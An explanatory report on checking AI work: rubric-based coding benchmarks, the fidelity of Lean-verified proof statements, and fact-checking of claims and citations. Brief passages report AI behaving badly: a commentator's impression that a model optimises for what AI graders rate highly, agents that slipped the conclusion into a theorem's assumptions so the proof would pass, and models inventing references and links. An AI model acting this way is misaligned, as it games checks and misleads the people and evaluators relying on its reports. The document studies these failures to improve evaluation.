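Both of these methods need an expert's time for every new output. With a rubric, experts do most of their work once. The coding company Cognition used rubrics in a benchmark it released in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each.

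For each task, the maintainer lists every criterion that would matter in a review, gives each one a weight, and sorts them into blockers and non-blockers. Blockers are requirements a patch must meet to be merged, such as a correct result, acceptable performance and no changes to unrelated files. Non-blockers are things like readability, which the maintainer would like but wouldn't insist on. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets the weighted total of all the criteria it meets.

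A rubric for the charity's list might have two blockers: the list must name individual homes, and it must treat the meters' figures as watt-hours. A note explaining the cut-off for low use might be a non-blocker worth 10%. A list missing only the note would score 90%. A list with only the unit wrong would score zero, as would an average in place of individual homes. That seems right, because the charity couldn't use either.

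Software then grades the patch. It runs tests for behaviour, checks how much of the project the patch changed, and runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. An AI model adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names, which avoids many of the unfair rejections in older benchmarks. For qualities that are hard to test, such as readability, an AI model reads the patch and grades it against the maintainer's written criterion.

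A careless rubric would have the same weaknesses as a careless test suite, so Lu and colleagues try to break each rubric before using it. The rubric's author submits a deliberately wrong or lazy solution to see whether it passes, then a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out.

In October 2026 the company released a new version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts particular emphasis on thoroughness, meaning requirements that nobody states but that a good programmer would infer. If the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, the agent should fix both. The tasks and criteria differ between versions, so a model's score on one can't be set against a score on the other. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode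 1.1* lists them separately for this reason. These are the highest scores in the comparisons that Cognition and Anthropic have published:

| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% | SWE-2, 50.0% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% |

A patch can lose points for problems that wouldn't stop a maintainer from merging it, so the share of mergeable patches is normally higher than these percentage scores.

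Blockers also make sense outside programming. In legal work, good formatting doesn't make up for citing a fake case. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

### Are reviewers just enforcing their taste?

Maintainers may be too strict, since the person who asked for a working program may not care whether its code follows the project's conventions. METR's baseline supports this somewhat, because maintainers rejected about a third of human patches that their projects had already merged. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments also varied widely, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference could come from the project or the reviewer.

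METR asked maintainers why they rejected each patch, partly to separate style from function. It counted poor code quality separately from patches that broke other code and from patches that didn't solve the problem or had bugs of their own. Maintainers found all three kinds of problem in patches that had passed the tests, but the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found that many of the additional passing patches didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The objection that maintainers reject patches over style therefore has more force for Opus 4 and GPT-5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

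The progress estimates offer another way to test this. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable but accepted only 68%, so many of the rejections were evidently over small things. If the same were true of the AI patches, counting those rated 80% or higher as successes should close most of the gap. METR tried this, and the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so small complaints may explain about a third of it. After adjusting for the human baseline, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores. The progress ratings don't measure function alone, because a maintainer can also give a low rating to working but messy code.

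Some reviewers' objections look like matters of taste but concern problems that could appear when the code is changed later. In one FrontierCode task, a project wanted all its warnings to go through a single new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the screen's error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the maintainer had made this grounds for rejecting the code. Lu and colleagues explain that the code works only if both routes always lead to the same place. If the function is later changed to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will end up there.

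Whether that matters depends on the stated aim. It matters to a project that will maintain the code for ten years, but someone who needs a script once can reasonably ignore it. When reviewers record style and function separately, as METR's reviewers did, each reader can decide which rejections to count.

### Reusing a rubric or looking afresh

The main argument for rubrics is that they save reviewers time. The 40 hours spent writing a FrontierCode task and its rubric are about as long as 22 reviews at GDPval's average of 109 minutes. Lu and colleagues run each model five times on each task, so a rubric could make up for those hours by the fifth model. This is a rough comparison between different kinds of work, but the saving is clearly large for a benchmark that people use repeatedly. A rubric also applies the same standard to every output, and anyone who disagrees with a criterion can point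 to it.

Writing a rubric can also expose faults that ordinary review missed. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because closer checking found subtle errors. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition confirmed with a human reviewer and reported to the project. A maintainer's acceptance is therefore good evidence that a patch is useful, but doesn't prove that it is correct.

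A rubric covers only the problems its writers anticipated. A reviewer new to the work can reject an output for a reason nobody wrote down, like the empty flats on the charity's list. Rubrics are also easier to game, especially where an AI model does the grading. In November 2026, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. That is one person's impression, but it is what one would expect if developers train models against such graders.

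Results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, show how far rubric scores and head-to-head comparisons can diverge. Anthropic reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 61.8% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 leads on Elo, 1800 to 1611. On the usual Elo scale, a lead that size means winning about three comparisons in four. The comparisons must reflect something that the rubric barely measures. This could be better judgement about what the reader needs or just nicer formatting, and somebody would have to read the documents to find out.

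Rubrics make most sense when many outputs answer the same request. Most everyday requests are one-offs, so it is usually quicker for the requester to look at the result. When there are too many outputs for that, a team can use a rubric to remove those with known faults, then have a person review a sample of the rest and reject any of them for any reason.

Even a careful reviewer is predicting whether the output will help. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure the change in people's ability to reach their goals, and that win rates and other judgements of outputs are poor substitutes. It gives 28 cases in support, including a health programme whose software predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need and enrolled too few Black patients. The cases are examples of failure, so they don't show how often good reviews mislead.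 Following people over time is also slow, and it is hard to know how they would have done without the AI. But a simple version is sometimes possible. For example, the charity could visit the homes on its list and a few that aren't, and count how many in each group are cold.

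## What is left to check when a proof is machine-verified?

A machine-checked proof covers every case in its statement, while a test suite tries only some inputs. A program also checks each step of the proof, which avoids the risk that a human reviewer will overlook a fault. But the program checks only the proof of a formal statement, which somebody had to write. People still have to judge statement fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement matches the informal claim it stands for. They also have to check whether the result is new and whether it serves their purpose.

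### What Lean guarantees

Most of the recent AI proofs that a machine has checked are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta…* describes Lean's two layers. A large outer layer translates what a person or model has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step.

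In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain of the proof, so Hales worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer confirm it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists other theorems that now have formal proofs, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

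Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about formal mathematics, argues that Lean code carries an important signal but that AI-written code needs some tests first. Xataka summarises them as four questions:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Software can do nearly all the work on the last three, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the AI model Claude. Dozens of people compiled it, and a comparison tool confirmed that it proved the intended statement. Lean has had bugs, so they also ran the proof through several kernels. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent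 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

The question about the statement was also easy to answer here. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge hadn't written. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) similarly argues that, for Fermat's Last Theorem, checking that a short statement is a faithful translation takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument. It also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

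Many results are not already stated in the library. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models, and about 45% came with Lean code. On 12 November, Xena noted that nobody had yet run the tests on them systematically.

### How a small change makes a theorem trivial

Every whole number is the sum of four squares. For example, 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². In symbols, where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist" and ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up:

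∀ n ∈ ℕ, ∃ a, b, c, d ∈ ℕ : n = a² + b² + c² + d²

Proving this takes some nontrivial number theory. Suppose whoever writes the formal statement types ℝ (all real numbers) in place of the second ℕ, so that a, b, c and d no longer have to be whole. The proof then takes one line, which sets a to the square root of n and the others to zero. Lean would correctly accept it, because the new statement is true.

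The order of the quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" parts, matters just as much. Take a weaker claim, that some fixed number k of squares is always enough:

∃ k, ∀ n : n is a sum of at most k squares

This still needs a real argument, because a single k has to work for every n. If the two quantifiers change places, k may depend on n:

∀ n, ∃ k : n is a sum of at most k squares

Now k can equal n, and 1² added n times does the job.

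A statement can also become empty because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real project on statistical learning, which a programmer later repaired in a change titled "Fix vacuity". The theorem concerned a series of random steps, each of which had to have an expected size of zero given everything known before it. An early version of the formal definition also required the size of each step to be known before the step took place. The expected size of a known step is just its size, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem applied only to a process that never moved.

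### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this sort of thing happens when an AI works through a long list of problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, the team at Google DeepMind gave the 700 that the site still marked as open to Aletheia, a research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical English and checks them itself. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians filtered these quickly, and experts then examined the survivors closely. They marked 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

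| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Grading the arguments involved some judgement, and five mathematicians never agreed on whether one proof had skipped too much. A proof checker would settle that kind of dispute. It would also reject the 137 flawed answers, if someone could translate them into Lean. That would leave 63 valid proofs, 50 of which would still address the wrong problem.

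Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. The website explains which conventions it uses, but the team hadn't given Aletheia that explanation. Writing each problem in Lean beforehand would have forced someone to choose a meaning, which might have prevented many of these errors. But that person could also have chosen the wrong meaning, and Lean would not have detected the mistake. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to read the argument in ordinary language to decide whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question.

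Current models would surely produce fewer flawed proofs than Aletheia did, and they may be better at guessing what a mathematician meant, but these improvements help less when the written problem is wrong.

### The missing condition in Erdős 75

Problem 75 on Bloom's list is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős asked whether there is an infinite graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite pieces all contain large sets of points with no lines between them. For any ε above zero, every piece with n points would have to contain more than n^(1−ε) such points once n is large enough.

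Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours in total but whose finite pieces need very few. With the right choice of graph, a piece with n points needs at most

log₂(log₂ n) + 3

colours. Points of the same colour have no lines between them, so the points of the most common colour form a suitable set. There are at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) of them, which exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n because the double logarithm grows so slowly.

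The argument is correct, but outside experts told the team that Erdős had meant to ask for a graph that also has only ℵ₁ points. Without that condition, the solver can also use much larger graphs. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left the condition out. A reviewer who compared a Lean version with that paper would have approved it.

Erdős stated the problem correctly in two other papers, so a reviewer who compared all three could have noticed the difference. Comparing versions is worthwhile for any older problem, though it cannot rule out a mistake that the author repeated every time. Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected statements for the problems that had misled Aletheia.

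### Errors in fully proved code

Translating a published paper is easier in one respect, because the translator can consult its definitions and proofs. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PAPER2LEAN*, had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean from start to finish. One agent wrote the formal version of each definition, lemma or theorem. Another compared it with the paper and sent it back for repair if the meaning had changed. Other agents then wrote the proofs. All 20 projects compiled with no proofs missing.

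Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two to a paper. They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. Lean had fully accepted the code containing the other 21. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items and 24 failures, so the rate may be nearer 95.2%.) The failures came from only seven papers, and in the worst of these a quarter of the items were wrong. A reader who needs one theorem will probably get a faithful statement of it, but someone who relies on the Lean version of a whole paper has about a one in three chance that it contains an error.

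In one failure, the original statement is that if a space has a certain property, the path of a moving point converges to a limit in a strong sense. The Lean version leaves out the moving point and assumes the same property it concludes. Its proof is the single word "id", Lean's name for a function that returns its input. The agents had compared this version with the original and passed it, probably because the original begins "By a similar argument" and the reader has to work out its claim from earlier pages.

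Agents can introduce errors while writing proofs. If they failed repeatedly, they could add an assumption to the statement. This is legitimate when the paper makes that assumption elsewhere, but in one case the agents assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish.

### Reviewing a statement clause by clause

Reading a formal statement and deciding that it looks about right won't reliably catch a ℝ in place of an ℕ. A more careful review goes through it piece by piece:

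1. Write out the informal claim in full, with any definitions and assumptions that the source gives elsewhere.
2. Match each object, condition, quantifier and conclusion to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, and check that the quantifiers come in the same order.
3. Go through the formal statement in the other direction and find a reason in the source for each assumption. An extra assumption means a weaker theorem.
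4. Open the definitions behind the names. A definition called "prime" could leave out part of what it takes to be prime.
5. Try to break the statement. Look for a one-line proof, and find at least one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

Checking the definitions often takes the most work. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. Most of them matter only to the proof, which Lean has already checked. A tool that filters these out leaves 14 for a person to read, according to Qiu and colleagues.

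A condition that seems to be missing may be in one of those definitions, but sometimes it really is missing. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts requires a two-dimensional object, but its Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI's notes on the code acknowledge the omission, so readers can decide whether it matters.

### Software that helps with the review

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, built LeanTrail, which takes a paper and a Lean project and reports which of the paper's results the project covers. For each result, ordinary search software finds 20 candidate statements in the Lean code. A language model then judges whether the paper's version has an equivalent among them, only a partial match, or no match.

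Conventional software separately checks whether the proof is finished. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't done yet, so a theorem can look finished while depending on a lemma that contains one. LeanTrail traces these dependencies and doesn't give the model the result. So although the model can be wrong about what a statement means, it can't cause an unfinished proof to be reported as finished.

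One of the projects formalised work on sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The paper's main theorem uses the same constant for every set. The Lean version lets the constant depend on the set, just as k could depend on n in the squares example. LeanTrail marked this theorem as a partial match. It marked another result as correctly stated but unproved, because its proof relied on a "sorry" further down.

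Venturim and colleagues compared LeanTrail's verdicts with two people's classifications of 98 results from three projects. Agreement was 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half of the 98 results were missing from the Lean code and easy to recognise as such, so the errors on the rest are more informative. About 18% of the results that Gemini judged complete, meaning faithfully stated and fully proved, were not. GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it missed about half of the results that were complete, often because of differences that the annotators considered harmless. Only seven results were complete, so these rates are rough. GPT-6 Sol is probably the safer choice for an audit, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading to check, whereas a missed fault may go unnoticed for years.

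LeanReviewBench tests only whether a model can tell if a formal statement matches an informal claim. Qiu and colleagues searched the development histories of 18 Lean projects for statements that might have been wrong at some point. They collected 197 informal claims, each paired with a formal version and the definitions needed to interpret it. In 110 pairs, the formal version differed in substance from the claim. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the right verdict on 82.7% of the pairs. A program that always answered "misaligned" would have scored 56%.

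Some of the labels may be wrong, because GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of each and a person looked only at the cases where Astra was unsure. If Astra was confidently wrong about a pair, a model that got it right would lose a point. The benchmark also counts a formal statement as misaligned if it is stronger than the original, which a mathematician might regard as a bonus. Even so, an error rate of about one pair in six is too high to leave the decision to the model when the theorem matters.

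### Is the result new, and is it the one people wanted?

When the mathematicians searched the literature, they found that nine of the 13 problems Aletheia had answered correctly already had solutions. Aletheia had taken five of its answers from published or unpublished papers. It had worked out the other four itself, but people later found those solutions elsewhere. One of those four problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered another. Of the remaining four problems, Aletheia had solved two completely and two in part.

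Feng and colleagues found this search, and working out what each problem really meant, harder than checking the proofs. At one stage they counted nine new solutions, before revising the count to four. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying or citing its source. A proof checker can't detect any of this, because it accepts a valid proof whether the theorem is old or new.

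A result can also be new and correctly stated but answer a different question from the famous one. The physicists reviewing OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, released a Lean proof that the theory exists in a certain sense. OpenAI had described this as part of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit points out that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI hadn't established. Woit is objecting to how the result was described and does not dispute the proof.

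Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives a milder example. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous claim about when certain maps can be reversed. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude disproved it in three or more dimensions. That settles the conjecture as people usually state it, but experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Liu asks people not to claim major progress on a famous conjecture after solving a weak variant of it.

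### Do mathematicians want solutions or understanding?

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners signed a declaration in September 2026, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

Tao and the other signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can now supply the solution without anyone going through that process, so the number of solved problems has become a worse measure of how much people understand. The signatories add that students also develop their skills by working on problems, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy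 a source of new ideas.

The Riemann hypothesis fits their argument. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so they learned little from confirmation alone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. If they were right, that new mathematics or connection is somewhere in the 17 million lines, and people are now looking for it.

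In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept proofs that relied on computers, and one human proof, the classification of finite simple groups, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI's proof may take a group of mathematicians, but Nguyen thinks that isn't necessarily a defect.

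Both sides therefore want understanding, but disagree about whether it will follow from proofs like these. Sometimes it has, as when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. Many now consider it worthy of a top journal, according to Liu. But this work takes time and willing experts, and the proofs are arriving quickly. Liu thinks people who understand an AI's solution and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used the AI to find it.

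The written explanation of a proof also needs checking. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may be reading an argument that Lean never checked.

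Other people who ask for proofs have simpler aims. An engineer who wants to know that a program can never open two valves at once may not care why the proof works. The engineer still has to check that the formal statement describes the program actually running, and that the valves respond correctly to the program's commands.

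## How are factual claims checked against the world?

Much of what AI models write consists of claims about the world, such as that a valve has opened or that a county pays a heating grant. A proof checker can't establish these claims. Checking them means finding evidence outside the text, which people and software do in roughly the same way.

### Checking one paragraph

Suppose the charity worker wants to tell the households she visits about financial help. In November 2026 she asks an AI model for a short briefing, and it writes this (the county, the grant and the study are all invented):

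> Fenwick County's winter heating grant pays $400 per household, according to the county's website. Last winter it reached 1,200 homes, according to the county's annual report. A 2024 study by Harper and Lin found that recipients made a fifth fewer hospital visits. Under the county's rules, any household below the income limit can apply.

A careful checker would take six steps.

1. Split the text into claims that can be true or false separately. A sentence is often too large a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences about people contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The briefing has four main claims. If it also called the grant generous, the checker would skip that as an opinion.
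2. Restore the context that each claim needs. Nobody can look up "last winter it reached 1,200 homes" without knowing what "it" is and which winter. The full claim is that Fenwick County paid its heating grant to 1,200 homes in the winter of 2025–26. This rewording takes "reached" to mean "paid", and another reading could change the verdict.
3. Decide what evidence would settle the claim. For the amount, it would be the county's current rules. For the number of homes, it would be a count of payments. Choosing before the search makes it harder to settle for whatever turns up first.
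4. Retrieve that evidence, and read the source itself instead of a search engine's summary of it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes AI agents that follow written procedures from human fact-checkers. These include a compulsory search for evidence against the claim and a test of whether sources are independent. Two newspapers that reprint the county's press release count as one source.
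5. Give a verdict: supported, contradicted or not enough evidence. One failed search for Harper and Lin's study doesn't prove that the model invented it.
6. Record the reworded claim, the passage that decided it, the date and the reason, so that someone else can check the verdict.

Some software skips the fourth step to save time. The agent in *EAVer* (2026) rates its confidence in each claim and runs a search only if a group of related claims includes one with medium or low confidence. If the agent is highly confident in the $400 and the related claims, it won't look them up, even if the $400 is wrong.

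For the briefing, the checker finds the following:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The grant pays $400 | The website does give $400, but the county cut the grant to $300 in September and hasn't updated the page |
| It reached 1,200 homes last winter | The annual report gives 1,200 applications and 700 payments |
| Harper and Lin found fewer hospital visits | No journal or database has the study, and the two researchers have never published together |
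| Any household below the income limit can apply | This is correct, but the money for this winter ran out in October |

### Existence, support, truth and completeness

The four claims fail in different ways, and each failure answers a different question.

- Does the cited source exist? Harper and Lin's study doesn't.
- Does the source support the claim? The annual report exists but gives a different number of payments.
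- Is the claim true? The website supports the $400, which is no longer correct.
- Does the text leave out something essential? Households can still apply, but they won't get any money.

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Whether a reference is real doesn't determine whether the claim it accompanies is true. Heating grants may well reduce hospital visits even if the reference cited for that claim is invented. Checking a text against its sources resembles verification, with the sources as the specification. It relies on the domain assumption that the sources are right, which someone has to check separately.

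The assumption can fail because a source is out of date, as the county's website is, because it was wrong from the start, or because it was never meant to be read as fact. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment and presented the jokes as reporting.

Completeness is hardest to check with this procedure, because a missing fact never appears on the list of claims. The checker has to list what the reader needs to know and then look for it in the text. That list depends on the stated aim. For example, a cold household needs to know first that the grant's fund is empty, but an economist writing a history of the grant could leave that out.

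### Automating the procedure

FActScore, from 2023, was an early attempt to turn the procedure into a number. For a text y and a chosen source of knowledge C, it is

FActScore(y) = (facts in y that C supports) / (all facts in y)

If C is the county's documents, the briefing would score 50%, because those documents support the first and last claims. But one of those claims is false, and the other would send people to an empty fund.

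Min and colleagues had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split the biographies into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% by ChatGPT and 71.5% by Perplexity, which could search the web. The percentages were lower for more obscure people and for facts that came later in the text.

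Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the knowledge source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia sometimes did contradict itself. Its text credited the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for one film, but a table listed only one. The freelancers also marked a true claim about the journalist Zamfir Arbore as unsupported because it was missing from his page, although it was on the page of the newspaper he worked for. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography with only one safe fact gets 100%.

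Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built software to estimate the score. SAFE, from 2024, extended this approach beyond biographies and used web searches for evidence. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extracts claims from a text, rewrites vague references such as "it", and removes irrelevant claims. The developers of VeriScore, a later system, objected that the last step also removed many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and uses the surrounding sentences as context. FaStFact, another successor, gathers longer passages as evidence because search snippets often contain too little information, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

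*GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that breaks each claim into parts, asks more than one independent AI reader a specific question about each part, and stores the answers with the passages behind them. Its developers tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that pairs claims with documents. They finalized the system before the test and ran every claim once, so they couldn't adjust it to the answers. It scored 79.51, about the same as the best published system. The benchmark averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50. Even the best checkers are therefore wrong about roughly one claim in five, though some of these errors may be faults in the benchmarks. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts rechecked 30 disputed claims from an older dataset and agreed with the software over the dataset's label in 28 cases.

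LLM-AggreFact also tests only whether the document supports the claim. On such a benchmark, the correct answer for the county's web page and the claim about $400 is "supported".

### Does the source exist?

Software can test links with little effort. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted links without one as invented. This slightly overcounts invented links, since the archive doesn't have every page.

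Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that run an ordinary search. But only two deep research agents were included, and their rates differed greatly. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models.

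Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the links failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the failure rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in health care.

The researchers then gave the same three models a tool for testing links and let them replace any that failed. On 435 of the questions, the failure rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. (A separate breakdown of the final answers gives a higher figure for GPT-5.1, with 1.8% of links invented.) The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated access, but nearly nine in ten of a sample of those were real. So there is little excuse for a dead link in a finished report. However, a model could pass the same test by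 linking every claim to the county's home page, even if that page didn't support the claims.

References in scientific papers are harder to test because many have no link. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a random 10% of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of journal papers.

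Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references without identifying individual ones, because a real title can be missing from the databases if it is obscure or if software garbled it. They used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this estimate, but papers with more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references.

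Searching by title also misses some invented references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), people checked 464 suspicious references from computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. One of these had the title and venue of a real paper, but every author listed was wrong.

A study in *The Lancet* counted individual invented references in biomedical papers instead of estimating an excess. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the study checked about 97 million references that had a standard identifier and found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabrication rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. This count is far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate, probably in part because invented references often have no identifier, but both studies found a steep rise.

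Peer review catches few invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The detection company GPTZero flagged references with its software and had people confirm them. The scan found 100 invented references in 53 papers, each of which three to five reviewers had read. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked every 2024 and 2025 paper from three language-technology conferences and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

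Courts have the same problem, but there is no comparable sample of filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had invented, usually fake citations. In an early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), a lawyer cited ten cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill, a company that reviewed the list, reported that it had 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

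These totals can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain fabrications that went unnoticed. The list includes a case only if someone noticed the fabrication, a court wrote about it and Charlotin heard of it. More scrutiny would lengthen the list even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

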